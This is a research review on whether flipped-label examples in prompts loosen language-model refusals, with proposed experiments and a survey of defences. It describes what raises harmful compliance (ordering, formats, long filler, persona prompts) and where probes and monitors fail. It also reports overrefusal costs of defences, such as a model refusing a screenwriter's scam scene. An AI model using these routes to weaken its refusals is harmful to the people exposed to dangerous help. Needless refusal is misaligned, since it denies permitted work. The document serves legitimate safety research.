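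Results from the instruction-tuned version are the best evidence so far that harmless material in a prompt can loosen refusals, and they suggest that flipped labels are most likely to have an effect in that version. If following flipped labels and answering dangerous requests both come from a general tendency to comply with the prompt, flipped labels should weaken refusals in the instruction-tuned version and have little effect after preference optimization.

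### Recent demonstrations count most

With 32 harmless and 32 harmful demonstrations, compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last and lowest when harmless ones followed them. The gap was about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo, while order had little effect on GPT-OSS. With only 16 harmful demonstrations out of 64, Gemma complied with 51.1 percent of requests when the harmful ones came last. In the other orders it complied with between 22 and 32 percent, not far above its rate of 22.4 percent with no demonstrations.

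This agrees with Gupta and colleagues' tests, in which models gave extra weight to recent coin flips. But distance from the final request cannot explain the dilution in Gemma and Llama. The harmless demonstrations always came first in the regression experiments, so adding more of them did not move the harmful ones further from the request.

Because of the order effect, a few normal exchanges after the reviews with flipped labels could hide an effect on refusals. A direct test should therefore place the harmful request immediately after the reviews in one version and after some normal exchanges in another.

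### Why harmless help is not an altered rule

Under the general-discount hypothesis, a model trusts its training less after seeing demonstrations that contradict it, such as a delighted review labeled "negative". Dai and Patel's results neither support nor refute this hypothesis, because their harmless demonstrations, such as an assistant giving a good answer to a cooking question, matched what training had led the model to expect.

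The two types of prompt could have opposite effects. If ordinary exchanges strengthen refusals in Gemma because they show a normal assistant, flipped labels might fail to strengthen them because they show an odd one. Suppose a model complies with 22 percent of harmful requests in an empty chat, 15 percent after correctly labeled reviews and 22 percent after flipped ones. Flipped labels would then make no difference compared with the empty chat, but would raise compliance by seven percentage points compared with correct labels. A study needs both comparisons to describe the effect.

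The study's harmful demonstrations contradict the model's training, but they are examples of the same behavior the test measures, so they cannot show whether a change in one rule spreads to another.

### Fabricated trials of toxic substances

Some prompts do contradict what a model learned in training about danger. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions that compare a medical treatment with an alternative, each paired with reports of the randomized trials that answer it. They replaced the treatment throughout the question and reports with one of four things, leaving the rest of the text unchanged: a made-up word, a real but unsuitable medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illegal substance such as mustard gas or heroin. A report might then describe heroin lowering patients' blood pressure.

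The study's nine models ranged from 7-billion-parameter open models to Llama-3.1-405B, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They could answer that the outcome was higher, lower, no different or uncertain. None refused a question on safety grounds. Without the trial reports, they chose "uncertain" more often for the replacements than for the real treatments. With the reports, they mostly gave the answer the trials had supported for the original drug, and the results for toxic substances resembled those for meaningless words.

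The models also seldom objected in their written reasoning. When they were given trial reports for toxic substances, up to 80 percent of their outputs showed no sign that anything was wrong. In some other cases, the model noticed a problem but explained it away, for example by treating a SIM card as a flat, absorbable surgical material. Even when the prompt encouraged skepticism, every model chose "uncertain" more often for the replacements than for the real treatments by an average of less than 13 percentage points. Two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, also received warnings from a second model that checked the evidence, but the warnings made only a small difference.

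A case study of Qwen2.5-7B suggests that the reports changed the model's internal representations as well as its final answer. Mo and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish the names of everyday objects from those of treatments, then applied it to each mention of "toaster" in a fabricated trial report. After about six mentions, the probe consistently classified the word as a treatment. It did not do so when "toaster" was inserted at random into unrelated trial sentences. The case study covers only one word in one model, but the result resembles what Lampinen and colleagues saw in long conversations, where the model's representation of a topic changed along with its answers.

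These results do not establish that evidence overcame the models' refusals. The models were asked what the studies showed, and someone can correctly report a fraudulent paper's conclusion without believing it. Refusing was also not clearly the right response. Mo and colleagues do not prescribe how models should treat all such evidence, though they argue that a confident summary without a warning is unsafe. Explicit objections to the toxic substances were rare even without the trial reports, so the models may have had little active resistance for the evidence to override.

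### A changed belief or a weaker commitment

If fabricated trials persuade a model that heroin treats high blood pressure, it might suggest a dose because its belief about what is harmful has changed, even though it is no more willing to harm people. If the model still represents heroin as dangerous and suggests a dose anyway, its commitment to avoiding harm has weakened. The refusal rate falls in both cases, but better checks on the evidence would help only with the false belief.

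Reviews with swapped labels contain no information about heroin, weapons or any other danger. If they lower refusals, a weaker commitment to refusing is a more likely reason than a changed belief about what is harmful. A model might still treat harmful things as harmless if it took the reversal to apply to everything. Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day conversation did reverse how Gemma represented answers to ethical questions, but it included an instruction to reverse every answer.

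There is good evidence that refusals can change while the recognition of harm does not. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, 

a 2026 paper, found that the direction for harmfulness in GPT-OSS is nearly at right angles to the one for refusal, with a cosine similarity of 0.16. The models in Cao and colleagues' study still separated harmful from harmless requests internally after fine-tuning had weakened their refusals.

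Changing only the wording of a request can have a similar effect. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) tested eight models on 116 requests for help with scientific misconduct and on edited versions of the same requests. When the edit turned a request for help into a question about whether the action was acceptable, the refusal rate rose from 52 to 88 percent. The models identified at least 94 percent of the edited requests as misconduct, so they often helped with requests they could identify as improper. Part of the increase may only reflect that disapproving of an action is easier than turning down a task.

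Social pressure can also change a model's answer without supplying any evidence. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that fabricated prescriptions can sway some models that answer questions about medical images, and that pressure from a user with no stated qualifications can reverse their answers within three turns. But a model that gives in on a fact may still refuse a harmful request. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) reports that making models more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they want to hear, had little effect on refusals, and that making them less sycophantic did not reliably improve refusals. If following a flipped label is a form of going along with the user, this is some evidence against spread to refusals.

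One fine-tuning result suggests the opposite. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught models the same false facts either by training them to assert each fact or by describing a coherent world in which it was true. The coherent description produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among models that had only learned to assert the fact, misalignment was higher the more strongly a probe still classified the true version as true (correlation 0.96, excluding one outlying fact about Pluto). Training a model to assert something it still represents as false seems to have caused more misalignment than getting it to represent the falsehood as true.

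A model that follows flipped labels is probably in a similar position, since it writes "negative" while other parts of the network still favor "positive". If the pattern carried over to prompts, labels that strongly contradict what the model has learned would affect its other behavior more than labels for which it has no prior preference. However, the correlation does not prove that the conflict causes the misalignment, and the same models showed no consistent loss of refusals.

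### Four prompts and one set of requests

A direct experiment could use the following four arms, with the same test requests at the end of each:

1. No examples, only the test request.
2. Reviews with correct labels.
3. The same reviews in the same order, with every label swapped.
4. The same reviews with each label drawn at random.

The three arms with reviews would have the same length and format and differ only in the label words. The arm with correct labels shows how a page of reviews affects refusals when no labels are altered. The arm with random labels separates the effect of a consistent reversal from the effect of disorder, because about half of its labels differ from what the model would predict, but they follow no rule. If refusals fell as much after random labels as after flipped ones, the reversal itself would not be the cause.

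Demonstrations are a better choice here than a sentence announcing that labels are reversed. When Li and colleagues tested Qwen3 base models, removing the demonstrations raised the rate of realistic answers by 30 percentage points, while removing only the written statement of the false rule raised it by 8. Their 700 families of false rules in seven subjects could also be used in a fifth arm that mixes many altered rules.

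The experiment has to confirm that the model adopted the reversed rule, since some of the small models Krishna Kumar tested still gave mostly ordinary labels after eight flipped demonstrations. Researchers could end some copies of each prompt with a new review to label instead of a request. In other copies, they could ask for a label after the model has answered the request, to check whether it is still following the rule.

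Half of the test requests should be harmless, including some that only sound dangerous. They show whether a prompt changes refusals in general or makes the model incoherent, and they help distinguish between the explanations. The table lists the result that would favor each explanation when flipped labels are compared with correct ones.

| Explanation | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
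| Task-only | Same refusal rate | Same answers |
| General discount | Fewer refusals, and fewer still after many kinds of altered rule | More factual errors |
| Character: careless clerk | Same refusal rate | More factual errors, especially after random labels |
| Character: malicious clerk | Fewer refusals, unless the prompt announces an exercise | More hostile or harmful advice |
| Everything reversed | Fewer refusals | More refusals and opposite answers |

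The last row follows from taking the rule literally. A model that extended the reversal to its own conduct would help with the weapon and refuse to share a soup recipe. A general discount predicts no new refusals of recipes, so researchers can use the harmless requests to distinguish the two even when the results for harmful requests are identical.

Random labels also help to test the general discount. They contain about half as many contradictions as flipped labels, so they should weaken refusals less than flipped labels do but more than correct ones do. To test the character hypothesis, researchers should write down which character they expect before they see the results. They could also tell the model who produced the labels, as in the comparison between a trainee and a saboteur.

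A final comparison would repeat all arms on the three published versions of OLMo. If flipped labels weakened refusals after instruction tuning but not after preference optimization, the effect would match what Dai and Patel found for harmless help. A general readiness to cooperate would then explain it better than a loss of trust in training.

### How many requests the test needs

Suppose that a model complies with 2 percent of harmful requests after correct labels and 7 percent after flipped ones. The usual standard is an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference (the power) at a significance level of 5 percent. If the arms are independent, the number of requests n per arm is:

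```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²
  = 7.85 × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.07 × 0.93] / 0.05²
  ≈ 266
```

With 266 requests per arm, the expected result is about 5 harmful answers in one arm and 19 in the other. The number of requests needed depends strongly on the starting rate. At Gemma's starting rate of 22.4 percent, detecting the same five-point rise takes about 1,170 requests per arm. Dai and Patel's collection of 1,404 requests would be large enough for either case, and at a starting rate of 2 percent it would be enough to detect a rise to a little under 4 percent.

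Every arm uses the same requests, so the arms are not independent, which can be an advantage. McNemar's test, which the study of scientific misconduct used, uses only the requests whose outcomes differ between two arms. If six requests succeed only after flipped labels and none succeeds only after correct ones, the two-sided p-value is 0.03. In the most favorable case, where flipped labels add harmful answers and remove none, about 155 requests are enough to detect a rise from 2 to 7 percent.

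If all 266 requests follow the same 32 reviews, the result might be due to something peculiar about those reviews, and adding more requests would not fix this. Liu and colleagues drew ten separate sets of examples for their main comparison and counted the variation between sets as part of the uncertainty. The same approach would suit flipped labels, with the order of the reviews varied as well.

A study that finds no significant difference in refusals may have missed a real effect. To show that any increase in compliance is too small to matter, researchers need to set a threshold in advance, say, two percentage points, and then check whether the whole confidence interval lies below it.

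### Confusion, copied formats and judging errors

Dai and Patel's measure counts every reply that is not a refusal, even a stray label, as compliance, so it can overstate how often a model gives harmful help. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) used the same classifier, WildGuard, but recorded refusal and harm separately. When the pretrained-only Olmo-3-7B did not refuse an unsafe request, WildGuard classified only 62 percent of its responses as harmful, and some of those merely repeated the request. An experiment on altered rules should therefore count refusals, usable harmful help and everything else separately.

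A long prompt can change how often a model refuses, even if it contains no altered rules. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added meaningless text to harmful tasks for AI agents. With 200,000 tokens of this text, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to about 40 percent. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80 to about 10 percent according to the paper's summary, though the results section describes a fall of only about half. A page of reviews is far shorter, so its length would probably have a smaller effect, but the direction is hard to predict for an untested model. Comparing a prompt of flipped labels with an empty prompt would mix the effect of the flipped labels with the effect of length.

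The format of the examples matters for a similar reason. In one experiment, Dai and Patel began every answer in the demonstrations with the same words. Llama copied a neutral opening in 86.9 percent of its refusals, so copying the format does not show that a refusal has weakened. Gemma almost never copied the opening when it refused. An opening that expressed eagerness to help raised harmful compliance by 9 to 16 percentage points in Llama and OLMo but lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. Because a few fixed words can raise or lower harmful compliance, they have to be identical in all arms that contain examples.

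The test request should also come as an ordinary new message, because presenting it as another item to label leaves little room for either a refusal or an answer. The judge should see only the request and the response, because the reviews would reveal which arm it is scoring.

Even a fairly accurate judge makes small differences harder to detect. If a judge of harmful compliance were as accurate as Liu and colleagues' judge, which flagged 85.1 percent of misaligned answers and correctly passed 98.9 percent of the others, true rates of 2 and 7 percent would appear as 2.8 and 7.0 percent. The difference would shrink from 5 points to 4.2, and the number of requests needed per arm would rise from 266 to about 410.

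Errors that differ between arms are more dangerous because they can create an apparent effect where none exists. A judge might mistake a refusal that begins with a copied label for compliance, which would happen only in the arms with reviews. Human raters who don't know which arm an answer came from can catch this. Four arms of 410 harmful requests give 1,640 answers. If most are plain refusals, people could read all the other answers and a random sample of the refusals.

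## Defences and what they cost

Nobody has yet shown whether flipped labels weaken refusals, but researchers have tested defences against related effects, such as models giving reckless advice after seeing reckless examples. A good defence has to preserve refusals while letting the model follow the altered rule on its intended task. Most tests so far measure refusals or misalignment, but not whether the model still follows the altered rule.

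### Marking text as evidence

Liu and colleagues tested a defense that needs no training. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro user messages that contained reckless advice and a request to continue in the same manner. Some requests were direct and others claimed a false authority. They then added a system message describing the advice as untrusted evidence, and left the user messages unchanged. A system message comes from an application's developer and outranks the user's. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, with 105 answers per condition.

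| Advice and request | No system message | With system message |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, direct | 53.3 | 0 |
| Finance, false authority | 40.0 | 0 |
| Sports, direct | 49.5 | 0 |
| Sports, false authority | 56.2 | 0 |

Zero misaligned answers out of 105 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.5 percent. The model judge was lenient, but that doesn't explain the zeros. Among 16 answers from the undefended prompts, it flagged only four as misaligned, while a human rater found 14. The same rater found none among 12 answers from the defended prompts.

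The model could still use the marked text. In a separate task, it had to find a verification code that appeared only in the untrusted block while an attacker tried to make it report the code as invalid. It gave the right code in all 64 cases in every defended condition. Without a system message, one attack reduced the number of correct answers to 15.

A second version put tags around the advice, both with and without a system message. The system message again reduced misalignment to zero. With tags alone, the false-authority request led to misaligned answers only 16.2 percent of the time for finance and 13.3 percent for sports, but the direct request worked about as well as before. Clear boundaries may therefore help on their own, but the experiment did not pair tagged prompts with untagged ones.

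The system message labelled the text as evidence and also carried more authority than the user, and the result doesn't show which of these mattered. The result also comes from one model and fixed attacks. Liu and colleagues did not test attacks optimised against the defence or spread over several turns.

Telling the model to treat the reviews only as evidence might stop it from adopting an altered rule that the user wants it to follow. The model can find a code just by reading the block, but a user who swaps the labels in the reviews wants the model to swap them too. The defence therefore suits search results and tool output better than examples a user has written for the model to follow.

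### Safety prompts combined with examples

Developers often put a safety instruction and worked examples in the same prompt, and the two can interfere. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of safety instruction in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A role-based prompt told the model that it was a safe and helpful assistant, while a task-based prompt told it that its task was to give safe and helpful answers. The researchers added three examples, either ordinary questions with answers or harmful requests with refusals, and then tested the models against six known types of attack.

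On one benchmark, example refusals raised Qwen-7B-Chat's share of safe responses under the role-based prompt from 94.6 to 99.1 percent, while ordinary examples lowered its share under the task-based prompt from 96.5 to 75.3 percent. These were the largest gain under the role-based prompt and the largest drop under the task-based prompt among the models tested.

The benefit for role-based prompts is doubtful. The paper's average gain of about two points leaves out Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, which lost 5.0 points with ordinary examples and 13.2 with refusals. The average loss for task-based prompts includes that model. When all five models are included, the role-based score changes by an average of +0.1 points with ordinary examples and −0.9 with refusals. Across all four benchmarks, the average changes with ordinary examples and refusals are −0.6 and −0.9 points for the role-based prompt,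 and −3.0 and −4.0 for the task-based one, with wide variation around each average.

Wang and colleagues suggest that examples reinforce a role but draw attention away from a task. However, the role and task instructions both came before the examples and both told the model to refuse harmful requests, so distraction should have weakened both. The study supports the narrower conclusion that even examples of good behavior can weaken a safety prompt in some models, so developers need to test the exact combination of model, prompt and examples they plan to use. None of the study's examples altered a rule, so flipped labels could have a larger effect on a safety prompt, a smaller one or none.

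### Stating where the rule applies

A prompt could also limit the altered rule itself, with a sentence such as "this reversal applies only to these labels". In the Bayesian example with three hypotheses, this sentence could change the ratio of 19 to 1 between "only this task reversed" and "everything reversed", which flipped reviews could not. If the sentence is 20 times more likely to appear in a prompt that reverses one task than in one that reverses everything, the ratio rises to 380 to 1. After four flipped reviews, the chance of a reversed answer on a new task would then be about 10.2 percent instead of 14.0 percent.

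A real model might give the sentence much less weight. Goworek and Dubossarsky's redefinitions and Camassa and Shiller's instructions often stopped working once later text contradicted them, so a statement of scope might lose its effect over a long page of examples. The statement may work best just before the subject changes.

Berczi and colleagues' tags kept a persona within a boundary that the examples demonstrated but no sentence stated. To test whether stating the scope helps, researchers could add a sentence limiting the rule's scope to one copy of a prompt with flipped labels and an irrelevant sentence of the same length to another, then compare refusals. They should also check that the model still swaps the labels, because a sentence that made it abandon the rule would protect refusals too, but the model would no longer do the task the user set.

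### Ordinary answers as counter-evidence

Ordinary examples in the prompt can show a model what the altered rule leaves unchanged. Berczi and colleagues tested how well such examples counteract a persona learned in training. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmless facts about Hitler, then filled the prompt with normal assistant replies. After two passes through the training data, the model identified as Hitler in 71 percent of answers, and the normal replies recovered 68 percent of the lost alignment. After five passes, it identified as Hitler in 99 percent of answers, and the normal replies recovered only 14 percent of the lost alignment.

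In log-odds, more training moved the starting point further than the prompt could move it back. Counter-evidence may work better against rules altered in a prompt, because it only has to outweigh other examples. But small amounts can backfire. In models trained for one or two passes, the first four to eight normal replies made the Hitler persona more common, and further replies made it rarer. Berczi and colleagues think the initial increase occurred because the models recognized the question-and-answer format of their training.

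Format mattered even more when the researchers trained a model to adopt the persona only between special tags. Normal replies inside the tags cut the rate of Hitler answers from 60 percent to zero, while normal replies without tags raised it to 72 percent. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the model keeps separate beliefs for tagged and untagged text, so normal untagged replies confirm that the persona applies only inside the tags. If each rate is based on 100 answers, as in the main experiments, the rise from 60 to 72 percent could be due to chance. It is more certain that the untagged replies failed to weaken the persona.

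Such separation would be partly welcome for altered rules. The model would still use the swapped labels on a page of reviews despite ordinary conversation around it, as the user wants. But that conversation might offer little protection if a harmful request arrived in the same format as the reviews.

A test that uses only ordinary chat messages would miss this problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a similar failure in models that fine-tuning had made misaligned. It examines three remedies: mixing harmless data into the training, fine-tuning afterward on good answers, and wording the training prompts to ask explicitly for the bad behavior. All three appeared to work on standard questions, but misalignment returned when the context resembled the original training data.

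### Training models to rank instructions

A system message protects refusals only if the model reliably ranks it above other text. Instruction-hierarchy training teaches an order of priority: the system message first, then the application developer, the user and the output of tools. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the ideal as a procedure that starts with all possible responses and works down from the highest-ranking instruction:

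```
Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ    if some response satisfies both
Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁         otherwise
```

Here Cᵢ is the set of responses that instruction i allows, and Bᵢ is the set that remains after the model has considered instruction i. Suppose the system message forbids help with weapons and the user asks for swapped labels. A response can satisfy both, so the model should swap the labels and keep refusing. If the user asks the model to reverse every answer, including refusals, no response to a weapons request can satisfy both instructions, so the model should ignore the reversal for that request. In principle, this separates the label swap from the reversal of refusals, as a defence against spread needs to do.

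Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, that a short program can grade. A second model wrote conflicting messages of lower priority and revised them after seeing how the first responded. The trained model's average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. When the system message contained a safety policy, unsafe behavior fell from 6.6 to 0.7 percent. The success rate of people who could earn bonuses for breaking the model fell from 36.2 to 11.7 percent of tasks. Adding a monitor that checked the answers lowered it to 7.1 percent.

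The training lowered some of the model's scores. Accuracy on hard science questions stayed at 83 percent, but the share of chat comparisons the model won against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71 to 66 percent, and a user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The losses were larger when Guo and colleagues removed the tasks in which a harmless request only looks forbidden. The table gives average scores in percent, and higher is better in every column.

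| Training tasks | Robustness | Avoiding needless refusals | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 77.3 |
| Without harmless lookalikes | 95.7 | 83.1 | 97.4 | 61.3 |

The version without these tasks gained less than two points each on safety and robustness but lost 16 points of helpfulness. It would look better if it were judged on safety and robustness alone.

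The procedure drops a conflicting instruction entirely, whereas *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to first reason about which instructions take priority, then reject only the conflicting parts of a request and help with the rest. If a single message asked a model trained this way to use new notation and drop its safety rules, the model could adopt the notation and keep the rules.

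It is unclear how well either method would protect against altered rules. Flipped reviews contain no instruction to stop refusing, so the model has no conflict to resolve unless it infers a wider reversal from the examples. Training sets can also omit whole types of conflict. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) found that sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained no conflicts between two goals, as opposed to conflicts between a goal and a constraint. Training on goal-goal conflicts made Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B follow the instruction hierarchy better on a range of new tasks. Training sets may similarly lack demonstrations that seem to contradict a safety policy, but this is a guess.

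### Training refusals to stay the same

Consistency training, a more direct defence, teaches a model to respond to a harmful request in a misleading context as it would to the request alone. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) collected between 830 and 1,330 cases for each model in which it refused a plain request but complied with a disguised version. They then trained the model to answer the disguised version with its own refusal of the plain one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this cut the success rate of attacks on one test from 67.8 to 2.9 percent.

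The model also answered substantially fewer harmless requests that look dangerous. A second method trained the model's internal activations, instead of its words, to match its activations for the plain request. The table compares the two methods on Gemini, in percent, averaged over two tests of attacks and two of harmless requests.

| What the training matched | Successful attacks | Harmless requests answered |
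|---|---|---|
| Words | 5.7 | 75.5 |
| Activations | 38.1 | 88.3 |

Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless lookalikes to the training data would reduce the excess refusals, which fits the results from GPT-5-Mini. They also tried preference optimization, which often stopped at least as many attacks as matching the words did but made the model refuse more harmless requests. Dai and Patel could no longer detect an effect of harmless examples on OLMo's refusals after its preference optimization stage. All of these methods rely on the model behaving well without the misleading context. If its answer without that context is unsafe, they train it to answer unsafely with the context too.

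In these experiments, the target responses stayed fixed during training. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead have the model write a new answer to the disguised request at each step. A frozen copy that sees only the plain request scores every token:

```
δₜ = log p_model(yₜ | disguised request, earlier tokens)
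     − log p_copy(yₜ | plain request, earlier tokens)
```

If the model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the copy gives it 0.05, δₜ is log 10, or about 2.3. Training makes such tokens less likely. When a separate attacker was trained against each model, this method blocked about 99 percent of attacks on requests that were not in the training data. In the paper's summary, the figure for training on fixed responses is 87 percent, but in the introduction 87 percent seems to be the attacker's success rate, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Training on fixed responses also lowered one model's score on a math benchmark by 28 points, and the new method largely avoided such losses.

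Neither study used altered rules as the misleading context. The following table sketches an untested proposal for such training.

| Examples in the prompt | Last message | Target response |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped reviews | Harmful request | The model's refusal without the reviews |
| Flipped reviews | Unrelated harmless question | The model's answer without the reviews |
| Flipped reviews | New review | The swapped label |
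| Correctly labeled reviews | New review | The ordinary label |

Training on only the top two rows could teach the model to ignore every page of examples. The third row trains it to use the altered rule, as symbol tuning did with arbitrary labels, and the fourth trains it not to swap labels by default. Tests should use other kinds of altered rule, such as false sums, to check whether the model has learned more than how to handle reviews.

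### Keeping activations near the assistant persona

Under the character hypothesis, refusals weaken because the model drifts away from its usual assistant persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for that drift in three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model play up to 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and averaged its activations for each role. They then subtracted the average over all roles from the activations of the ordinary assistant to get a direction, the Assistant axis. A model's position along this axis shows how close it is to its default persona.

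Their defense, activation capping, sets a minimum for this position:

```
h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)
```

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along that axis, and τ is the minimum allowed position. With τ = 5, a position of 8 is unchanged because min(3, 0) = 0. A position of 2 gives min(−3, 0) = −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the position to 5. The best results came from applying the formula to eight neighboring layers in Qwen 3 32B and sixteen in Llama 3.3 70B, with τ near the ordinary assistant's average position.

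On 1,100 prompts that assign the model a harmful persona, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent, while scores for instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence held up. But without the cap, such prompts had succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time across the three models, so a 60 percent cut would still leave roughly 26 to 35 percent succeeding. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the minimum by their effect on these same tests, so the results may be somewhat worse on new prompts. The tests included no leading models and none that used step-by-step reasoning.

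Distance from the assistant is also an imperfect measure of harm. The angel and demon roles lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role produced more harmful answers. Across roles, the position in one reply correlated only moderately with harmful answers in the next reply (0.39 to 0.52).

The cap might do nothing about flipped labels. In Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, well-defined tasks kept models close to the assistant persona, and labeling reviews is a well-defined task. If refusals weakened while the model stayed in its normal range, the cap would not take effect. Researchers could check this by measuring how close the model is to the assistant persona at the start of its reply, after flipped labels and after correct ones.

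Fiction writing is more likely to suffer. Requests for a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant persona, and none of the four benchmarks measured creative writing. A cap that keeps a model from adopting a demonic persona might also make the villains it writes sound too mild and professional.

### Why a fixed probe can misread a conversation

Instead of changing activations, a developer could monitor them with a probe and stop the conversation when the probe detects a problem. The probe's weights reflect how activations differed between, say, true and false answers in the prompts used to fit it. The same answer may produce different activations in another context, but the probe still applies the old weights.

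Lampinen and colleagues' factuality probes failed this way in some conversations, even when fitted to withstand opposite day. The researchers also tried a method that finds the direction without labeled answers. In long conversations, it usually did worse than chance on the conversation's topic and was not consistently reliable even on general facts.

Activation capping also relies on a fixed direction, so it could fail for the same reason. Lu and colleagues replayed several long conversations with the cap, including one in which the uncapped model had encouraged a user's delusions, and the capped model gave more careful replies instead of the harmful ones. This suggests that the axis keeps its meaning over some long conversations, though the researchers had chosen these conversations as examples of drift. A probe or cap meant for altered rules needs its own test on prompts that contain them.

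### Measuring safety and adaptability together

A model that ignored all altered rules could pass every test of whether such rules weaken its refusals, but it would be worse at new notation, fiction and custom tasks. Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training might teach models to ignore too much of a prompt, and they do not consider their own checks exhaustive. In an example from Han and colleagues, the trained model refuses to write a film scene about a scam, just as it would refuse to write the scam itself. They count this refusal as a success, but it might also block a screenwriter's legitimate request.

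Existing benchmarks partly measure how much a defence reduces a model's ability to learn from context. *CL-bench* (2026) consists of expert-written tasks that depend on new or obscure knowledge in the prompt. GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9 percent of 1,000 sampled tasks without that context, so a defence that made a model ignore its context would sharply lower its score. One of the benchmark's four groups of tasks involves applying a system of rules, according to *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026). Twelve methods designed to help models learn from context brought only limited gains, so developers may find it hard to restore any ability that a defence removes.

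*Inverse IFEval* (2025) gives models instructions that go against habits they acquired in training. This is closer to altered rules than new knowledge is, because new knowledge need not contradict anything the model already knows. Leading models often fell back on their trained habits, so part of the rigidity exists before anyone adds a defense.

To compare defenses, researchers could put the same altered rules in every prompt and measure three things: the share of harmful requests the model refuses (S), the share of harmless requests, including dangerous-sounding ones, that it answers properly (H), and the share of new items on which it follows the altered rule (A). Irpan and colleagues chose between versions of a model by the harmonic mean of safety and helpfulness, which is low if either is low. It extends easily to three measures:

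```
score = 3 / (1/S + 1/H + 1/A)
```

The table applies both versions to two imaginary models, with all values in percent.

| Model | S | H | A | Mean of S and H | Mean of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores altered rules | 99 | 95 | 10 | 97.0 | 24.9 |
| Keeps them to their task | 95 | 93 | 85 | 94.0 | 90.8 |

The model that ignores the rules does better on the two-part score, while the other model does much better on the three-part score. Neither score should settle the choice alone, since the other model also complies with five times as many harmful requests. For the most dangerous requests, a developer could first set a minimum for S and compare H and A only among models that meet it.

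A also needs a baseline from the same model without the defense, because some models hardly follow flipped labels to begin with. A should include only rules that the model ought to follow, so the false scientific rules in *When Context Misleads* belong in a separate score, where resisting the rule counts as success.
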